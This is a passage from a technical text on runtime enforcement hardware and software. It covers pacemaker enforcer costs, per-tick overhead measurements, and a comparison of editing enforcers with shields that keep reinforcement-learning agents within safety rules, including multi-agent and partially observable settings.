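easy-rte's experimental "product" option builds the combined automaton in the parser, before the compiler derives any corrections. Each correction therefore takes all the rules into account. PRETgroup's example combines two pacemaker policies, generates the Verilog and runs EBMC with a single command.

*Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware*, published in 2019, reported that its pacemaker circuits used little time and power. Roop gave detailed figures for such circuits in a 2021 talk, comparing products with single policies that cover the same rules and appear to be written by hand. In these figures, logic elements are the chip's basic units, and the location counts include qᵥ.

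| Rules | Locations | Timers | Transitions | Logic elements | Checking time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | under 0.01 |
| Each of the other four alone | 3 | 1 | 5 | 158 | under 0.01 |
| First four, single policy | 5 | 2 | 13 | 335 | 0.06 |
| All five, single policy | 5 | 2 | 19 | 343 | 0.08 |
| First four, product | 9 | 3 | 84 | 494 | 0.06 |
| All five, product | 17 | 4 | 304 | 761 | 12.6 |

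The product of all five rules has one location for each combination of their non-violating locations, plus qᵥ. The first rule has one non-violating location and the others have two each, which gives 1 × 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The single policy is smaller partly because three of the rules measure time from the last ventricular beat and can share a timer, whereas the product gives each rule its own.

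Adding the fifth rule increased the product's checking time about 200-fold, to twelve seconds. That is acceptable for a check that runs once per design, but a few more rules could make it impractical. The circuit grew much less. Five separate enforcers would need 8 + 4 × 158 = 640 logic elements, plus a circuit to combine their answers, so composition saves little space with so few rules. Its advantage appears with many policies, as Panda et al. and Baird et al. found.

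Signals pass through two registers, so the enforcer delays them by two clock cycles. For the single policy with all five rules, this is 206 nanoseconds at the highest clock speed. At 100 kHz, the speed Roop used to estimate power, the delay is 20 microseconds, and the circuit uses about 0.07 milliwatts of dynamic power. The delay at 100 kHz is longer than the software delays below, although Roop describes the hardware's delay as an order of magnitude smaller than that of software enforcers. Either delay is negligible for a heart that beats about once a second.

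### An acceptance list

Before using a combined enforcer, a designer should test five things:

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Sound for every property | Attach one monitor per property to the released events, and use a model checker to search for a violation |
| No needless edits | Check that the enforcer releases an event unchanged whenever all the monitors would accept it |
| No blocking | Search the product for a location with no safe event, or find one event that is safe from every location of every automaton |
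| Every part agrees on the last event | After each tick, compare each enforcer's location and counters with those of its monitor |
| Worst-case time fits the tick | Add up the longest paths through the program and the enforcers, including any merging |

Someone other than the policy's author should write the monitors from the natural-language rule, because a monitor generated from the policy file would repeat any mistake in it. If the designer has removed blocking locations from the properties, the test for needless edits must use the resulting properties.

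Tests on the running system need a program that misbehaves irregularly. For the chain with "no long silence" and "odd ticks off", a program that emits R with probability 1/2 at each tick has a one-in-four chance of exposing the violation in the first two ticks.

A timing analyser can find the worst-case time of a hardware enforcer from the slowest path through the circuit. For a software enforcer, the designer has to bound the time of every branch, including those that make edits.

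### What enforcement costs per tick

Pinisetty and colleagues measured software enforcers on SCCharts models in 2017. They ran each model five times for 1,000 ticks with random inputs, with and without an enforcer, on a 1 GHz ARM Cortex-A7 processor. The table gives mean times per tick, and the added time is the mean with the enforcer minus the mean without it.

| Model | Properties | Without enforcer (µs) | With enforcer (µs) | Added time (µs) | Increase |
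|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty program | 0 | 0.654 | 0.752 | 0.098 | 15% |
| ABRO | 1 | 1.208 | 1.565 | 0.357 | 30% |
| ABO | 1 | 0.998 | 1.368 | 0.370 | 37% |
| Reactor | 2 | 1.587 | 2.137 | 0.550 | 35% |
| Faulty heart | 2 | 1.346 | 1.869 | 0.523 | 39% |
| Simple heart | 2 | 2.175 | 2.825 | 0.650 | 30% |
| Traffic light | 3 | 4.039 | 4.707 | 0.668 | 17% |
| Pacemaker | 2 | 7.302 | 8.318 | 1.016 | 14% |
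| Pacemaker and faulty heart | 2 | 9.195 | 10.306 | 1.111 | 12% |

For the models with properties, the increase ranges from 12% to 39%. Among those with two properties, the added time ranges from 0.523 to 1.111 microseconds. This doesn't fit Pinisetty and colleagues' explanation that the percentage falls for larger models because calling the program adds a constant amount of time. The pacemaker and heart together take only about 0.05% of a 20-millisecond tick.

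These results show that an editing enforcer for a few simple rules can be fast enough for a pacemaker. They cannot show how the added time grows with the number of properties, because no model was run with different numbers of them. Enforcement adds less time to the traffic light, which has three properties, than to the pacemaker, which has two. The timings also don't show whether separate enforcers interfere with each other.

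Wu and colleagues measured smaller percentage overheads on the water treatment plant that Lanotte and colleagues had used. They ran each case ten times for 100,000 steps on a laptop processor. Enforcement added between 0.27% and 0.45% for four of the policies, and about 1.4% for the policy that edits both a sensor reading and a command. These overheads were between 0.13 and 0.64 microseconds per step. The percentages are low partly because each simulation step already takes 47 microseconds.

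Wu and colleagues attribute the 1.4% to state-space explosion, but that policy has no more locations than the simpler overflow policy for the same tank. Its extra comparisons and edits are a more likely cause. Each of Wu and colleagues' blocks enforces only one policy, and the designer has to combine the blocks.

Two of their policies show why this needs care, because they can conflict. One keeps a pump off when its tank is empty. The other keeps the pump running for at least five ticks unless the tank is empty. This exception does not prevent the conflict because, as drawn, only the first policy treats a level exactly at the low mark as empty. If the level stays at the mark just after the pump starts, the first policy requires the pump to be off and the second requires it to be on. A product enforcer could satisfy both only by changing the level reading. The enforceability test would not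 reveal this, but a list of the inputs that the product enforcer overwrites would.

Pearce and colleagues used easy-rte to build enforcers into the input/output modules of industrial controllers, where they can block harmful commands from a compromised controller. They tested several benchmarks and described the overhead as "extremely minimal". *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) argues that this approach does not scale naturally to networks of controllers, because every enforcer must know the state of all relevant signals and commands. If some of those signals come from another controller, the worst-case time for a tick must also include the network delay.

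## Choosing between an enforcer and a shield for a learning agent

A learning agent improves by trial and error, so without protection it will sometimes try harmful actions. An editing enforcer and a shield can both prevent this without access to the agent's internal workings. The main difference is that a shield is not allowed to change the inputs. This affects how a designer computes the shield, which assumptions about the environment it relies on, and what the agent learns. The terms overlap in the literature. For example, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys shields as runtime enforcers for AI systems.

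### Correcting a program for at most k ticks

The first shields protected hardware circuits that were too complex to verify. The shield in *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) reads a circuit's inputs and outputs and replaces any output that would break a rule. Like an editing enforcer, it must respond within the tick and cannot halt the system.

One example is a set of traffic lights where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have a green light at the same time, and both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. Both lights must also be red for at least one tick between a green light on one road and a green light on the other.

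Suppose the farm road has a green light, no emergency vehicle is near, and the controller turns both lights green by mistake. For the next two ticks, the controller gives only the highway a green light. The table compares a shield with an enforcer that always picks the nearest safe event.

| Tick | Controller's output | Nearest-event enforcer | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both green | farm road green | both red |
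| 2 | highway green | both red | highway green |
| 3 | highway green | highway green | highway green |

The enforcer changes only one light in tick 1, but the highway then cannot turn green in tick 2, so the enforcer has to edit again. The shield edits only once because it turns both lights red, which allows either road to turn green next. An editing enforcer could do the same, since it may use any safe replacement, but the designer would have to specify that choice, whereas shield synthesis finds it automatically.

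A k-stabilizing shield may change the program's output for at most k ticks after an error, including the tick of the error. The traffic-light shield has k = 1. If k is greater than 1 and the program makes a second error during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode for the rest of the run, in which it still enforces every rule but no longer limits how much it changes the output. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the recovery period instead. The shield deviates from the program's output while the property holds throughout, although Pinisetty and colleagues write that a shield may deviate from the property for k ticks.

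For some properties, no finite k is enough. Suppose a program has outputs P and Q, and must either emit P without Q in every tick or never emit P. If it starts by emitting both, the shield has to commit to one of these options. The program may then follow the other forever, so a single error can lead to endless corrections. An editing enforcer exists for this property because the definition of an enforcer doesn't limit how long it can edit.

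Looking for the smallest k also takes time. Bloem and colleagues tested nine combinations of properties for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. Synthesis took 0.1 seconds for one property and 242 seconds for one set of four. It did not finish within an hour for three of the nine. The method starts from the product of all the properties' automata, and its worst-case time is exponential in the size of that product.

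### The game behind a shield

A designer computes a shield by solving a game between the environment and the shield. In each tick, the environment chooses an input and the shield then chooses an output. The shield wins if the run never violates the property. The locations from which it can always win form the winning region, which the designer finds as follows:

1. Start with all the non-violating locations.
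2. Remove every location where some input has no output that leads to a remaining location.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

If the initial location remains, a shield exists. The procedure is similar to removing blocking locations, but an editing enforcer needs only one safe event in each location, whereas a shield needs a safe output for every input.

The rules "if A then R" and "if A then not R" show the difference. A single enforcer for both rules suppresses A before the program runs. A shield cannot suppress A, and no output satisfies both rules when A arrives. The procedure therefore removes the initial location, and no shield exists. The designer could assume that A never occurs, but if A does occur, the shield can't prevent a violation.

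Solving the game also reveals conflicts that develop over several ticks. "Acknowledge" requires R in the tick after A, and "no repeats" forbids R in two ticks in a row. As before, the "acknowledge" part of the product state is a₁ if the last tick contained A and a₀ otherwise, and the "no repeats" part is n₁ if the last tick contained R and n₀ otherwise.

| Round | Removed locations | Reason |
|---|---|---|
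| 1 | (a₁, n₁) | No output satisfies both rules |
| 2 | (a₁, n₀) | If A arrives again, the required R leads to (a₁, n₁) |
| 3 | (a₀, n₀), (a₀, n₁) | If A arrives, every safe output leads to a removed location |

For an editing enforcer, the removal procedure stops after the first round, because the enforcer can delete a request that arrives at a bad time. A shield has to answer every request, so it loses from the start. The shield can win if the designer assumes that A never occurs in two consecutive ticks. Location (a₁, n₀) then stays in the winning region, and the shield only has to keep R off whenever A arrives. This assumption is reasonable if the sender waits for an acknowledgement before making another request. Otherwise, the designer can weaken "acknowledge" as described earlier.

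### Adding a model of the environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to earn more reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts shields to this process in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

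Both kinds need an abstract model of the environment. The model must cover every way the environment could make an action dangerous, but it need not describe everything the agent has to learn. The designer combines the model with the safety automaton and solves the resulting game.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out every second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after it opens or closes. The agent has to learn to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

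The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield has to act while the level is still acceptable, because at 99 litres the agent may not be able to close the valve in time. The game for this example has 602 states, and synthesis took less than a second.

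An editing enforcer with the same rules but no model would give much weaker protection. The rules pass the enforceability test, but when the sensor reads 100 litres, the enforcer changes the reading, and the real tank overflows.

A shield's guarantee depends on its model. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the tank. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield when they solve the game. The shield can therefore ignore cases that the model rules out, but it guarantees nothing once such a case occurs.

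The comparison so far is as follows.

| | Editing enforcer | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What it may change | Inputs and outputs | Outputs or actions only |
| What it assumes about the environment | Nothing | Nothing in the 2015 design; an abstract model in reinforcement learning |
| How a designer computes it | Find one safe event for each location | Solve a game in which every possible input has a safe answer |
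| What it passes on | One event | One action, or a set of allowed actions |

An enforcer is easier to build because it needs no assumptions about the environment, but its guarantee holds only for the events after it has edited them. A shield leaves the inputs unchanged, so its guarantee applies to the real environment if the sensors and the model are accurate.

### What a corrected action does to learning

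When a post-shield replaces an action, the reward that follows is for the replacement action. Suppose an agent chooses to accelerate, but the shield makes the car brake and the agent receives a reward of 2. If the agent's software records this as the reward for accelerating, the agent will learn the wrong value for that action.

Alshiekh and colleagues therefore report the executed action to the agent, which credits the reward to that action. They let the agent either penalize the action it originally chose or give it the same reward as the replacement. This decision matters most if someone later removes the shield.

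| Method | What the agent learns about the unsafe action | If the shield is later removed |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield with a penalty | Its estimated value falls | The agent will probably avoid it, but this is not certain |
| Post-shield with the same reward | Its estimated value approaches that of the replacement | The agent may choose it often |
| Pre-shield | Nothing directly, because the agent never tries it | The result depends on its initial value or on generalisation from other actions |

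None of these methods makes the agent safe without the shield, so the shield must stay in place after training. The agent improves the performance of a system that includes the shield. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) explicitly measures the total reward of the agent and shield together.

Shielding need not slow learning. Alshiekh and colleagues tested it in grid worlds, a driving simulation, the water tank and the video game Seaquest. In the driving simulation, the shielded agent learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also found the best policy sooner in the water tank. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance.

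How the agent got credit affected the results in one grid world, where a robot had to avoid another moving robot. The agent could submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest path. The others settled on worse paths.

Standard proofs that a learning algorithm converges still apply to a shielded agent under two conditions. First, the agent must see the shield's state. In the water tank, closing the valve at a given level may be allowed or forbidden depending on how recently the valve opened, so the agent needs that information too. For simpler rules, the environment's state may already contain everything the agent needs. Second, the shield must choose replacement actions the same way throughout training. It may choose at random, as long as the probabilities stay fixed. An enforcer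 with a fixed table of edits also meets the second condition.

### What an edited observation does to learning

Editing an input can cause a more serious problem, because the agent then learns from a false state. In the example of the robot on the table, the enforcer might replace every sensed position beyond the edge at 10 with 10. The agent then observes 10 and chooses the command −1.

- If the robot really is at 10, it moves to 9, and the agent next observes 9.
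- If the robot really is at 12, it moves to 11, and the enforcer again reports 10.

The same observation and action lead to different results, and the agent cannot tell which case it is in. The convergence argument for shields no longer applies, because the agent's observations do not contain the real state. The agent also cannot learn a separate way to recover from position 12, because it never observes that position.

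Adding such an enforcer after training also makes the policy's response hard to predict, because the policy learned from accurate readings and may not have encountered a position that stays at 10 while the robot moves. If the designer intends to edit inputs, the enforcer should be present during training. The designer should also record the original readings so that engineers can tell a sensor fault from a robot that has left the table.

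Editing a request causes less trouble, but the reward must also use the edited request. If the enforcer changes the robot's destination from 15 to 10 and the reward still depends on the distance to 15, the agent gets a lower reward for going to 10 as instructed.

An editing enforcer can also surround a neural network that has finished learning. The network takes the program's place in the editing loop and must respond within the tick. A post-shield works with a finished policy in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues used neural networks as the agents in the driving simulation and in Seaquest, although those agents were still learning.

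### When some risk is unavoidable

The original shields for learning agents forbid any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In an environment with random events, this may leave the agent with almost no permitted actions. Much recent work therefore allows a small risk of violation.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a later violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, it allows those with the lowest risk.

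This threshold applies to each action, not to the whole run. Suppose the agent can repeat an action that has a 5% chance of causing an accident. With a threshold of 5%, the shield allows the action every time, because it calculates the risk each time as if the agent will behave safely afterwards. After ten repetitions, the probability of an accident is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. They require a limit on the probability of an accident over the whole run, and also require the shield to leave every policy within that limit unchanged. One example rules out having both:

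1. Chance sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with probability 1/2.
2. Each room offers a safe action and an action that certainly causes an accident.
3. The limit on the probability of an accident is 1/2.

A policy that takes the dangerous action only in the first room meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only in the second. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged must allow the action in both rooms, and therefore also allows a policy that always causes an accident. The shield observes only the room the agent has entered, so it cannot check what the agent would have done in the other.

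A designer therefore has to give up part of one requirement. Heck and colleagues developed shields that keep the probability limit and become more permissive as they process records of earlier decisions. These shields can use the whole history of a run, but may need many records before they allow much more than a cautious shield. In their experiments, a shield based on worst-case assumptions about the rest of the policy allowed the same actions as the original kind of shield. A shield based on best-case assumptions blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but gave a weaker guarantee.

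Building the model is still a major obstacle. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists methods that learn a model or simulate possible futures, but most of the shields it describes assume that the safety-relevant part of the environment is fully known. Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement learning research has rarely used shields, partly because writing these models requires expertise in formal methods.

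The TempestPy library connects shield synthesis to Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for learning environments. It can also treat other agents as opponents in a game, which protects against their worst possible behaviour. TempestPy generates the models automatically for a set of small grid worlds. For other environments, the designer still has to write the model and a function that maps each observation to one of the model's states.

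### Splitting a shield among several agents

Combining shields raises the same problems as combining enforcers. Post-shields in a chain can undo each other's corrections. Pre-shields already output sets of allowed actions, so a designer can intersect these sets, but the intersection may be empty.

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) avoid most of these conflicts by giving each agent its own shield. In one case study, ten cars drive in a line. The front car behaves randomly, and a learning agent controls each of the other nine. Every second, each agent chooses to brake, accelerate or keep its speed. The distance between neighbouring cars must stay between 0 and 200 metres.

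If each shield is responsible for the distance to the car in front, only the last car's shield can guarantee that distance, because the other cars could be hit from behind. In the model, a collision leaves both cars at a standstill and out of control, so the car that was hit can no longer keep a safe distance from the one ahead.

Brorholt and colleagues solved this by adding assumptions in order from the back of the line. The shield for the last car guarantees that the car will not hit the one ahead. The next car's guarantee can depend on that one, and so on up to the front. This order prevents circular reasoning, in which two shields each work only if the other does. The shields do not need to communicate while the cars are moving.

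This made synthesis much faster. For three cars, computing a single shield was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. With the maximum distance reduced to 50 metres, the single shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents could use a copy of it.

The guarantees also made learning easier. A car that never hits the one ahead cannot affect it, so Brorholt and colleagues could train the agents one at a time, starting at the front. The agents were trained to minimise the sum of the distances between cars. They reached 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random behaviour. The best result from MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training several agents together, was 16,854, but those agents had no shield and achieved the lower sum by driving so close together that they risked crashing.

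In the second case study, ten chemical production units supplied each other and two consumers. The original requirement was for no unit to overflow and for the two units supplying the consumers never to run dry. One of these two could not be sure of having material unless its suppliers did too, so Brorholt and colleagues extended the second requirement to every unit. Computing the shields took less than a second. Training the agents one at a time led to a cost of 172, compared with 291 for MAPPO and 292 for a single shielded policy that controlled all the units.

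The theorem behind this method requires the combined shield to allow at least one joint action in every state. This is usually easy to satisfy because each local shield restricts a different agent's action, much as enforcers with no signals in common cannot interfere with each other. Finding the guarantees is harder, and Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

### Splitting a shield when the agent cannot observe everything

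A shield for an agent with limited sensors has to track the set of states the agent might be in. With n states, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, so the computation can become too large. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into regions and computes a smaller shield for each. Each regional shield also covers the states just outside its border, so it can prevent the agent from stepping into danger there. The agent may take only actions that all the regional shields allow.

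Carr and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a grid with traps but does not know exactly where it started or how far each move will take it. In Intercept, it tries to catch a robot before the robot leaves the grid. The table gives the synthesis times for some of these tasks.

| Environment | Single shield (s) | Regional shields (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 grid | 1 | 2 |
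| Obstacle, 10 × 10 grid | 598 | 55 |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 grid | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 grid | timed out | 1,605 |
| Intercept, largest version | timed out | 4,601 |

The regional shields were slower than a single shield for the smallest grid, but they could handle some larger environments that a single shield could not. Carr and colleagues describe the gain as two orders of magnitude, but the environment sizes they list show smaller gains. In Intercept, for example, the largest environment had 9,690 states with a single shield and 49,235 with regional shields, about five times as many.

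Agents without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards, while agents with a single shield or regional shields committed none. During learning, agents succeeded in 90% of runs with a single shield, 75% with regional shields and 25% without a shield. After learning, agents with either kind of shield succeeded in 95% of runs.

Carr and colleagues prove that any action allowed by all the regional shields is safe, but not that such an action always exists. For example, if the agent could be in either of two regions, and only moving left is safe in the first while only moving right is safe in the second, the two shields have no allowed action in common. A single shield for the whole environment would prevent this uncertainty about the agent's position whenever possible. The conflict between regional shields is delayed, like those between editing enforcers,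 so the designer should check for it before training begins.

### Which one to use

The choice depends mainly on whether changing an input also changes what happens in the real world. If the input is a request that the system can refuse, an enforcer that edits inputs can prevent problems that a shield cannot, but if the input is an accurate measurement, changing it only hides the problem.

| Situation | Suitable choice | What to check |
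|---|---|---|
| Inputs are requests, or a sensor may be faulty or under attack | Editing enforcer | What each overwritten input would mean if it were true |
| Inputs are reliable, and danger develops over several ticks | Shield with an environment model | Whether the model covers everything the environment can do |
| Inputs are reliable, and the rules concern only signals | Shield without an environment model, or an enforcer that edits only outputs | Whether every input always has a safe output |
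| The agent is still learning | Pre-shield | Whether the learning algorithm can restrict its choice to a list of actions |
| The policy is finished, or the agent cannot use such a list | Post-shield | Whether the replacement action is safe in every state where the shield uses it |
| Some risk is unavoidable | Shield that limits the risk of the whole run | How many safe policies it blocks |
| Several agents act independently | One shield per agent | Whether each shield relies only on guarantees earlier in a fixed order |

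A system may need both an enforcer and a shield. For the robot on the table, an editing enforcer could restrict the requested position while a shield prevents commands that would drive the robot over the edge. The shield should receive the original sensor readings, because an edited position would put its model in the wrong state. It should also act last on each command, because an enforcer that edited the command afterwards could replace a safe action with one the shield had ruled out.
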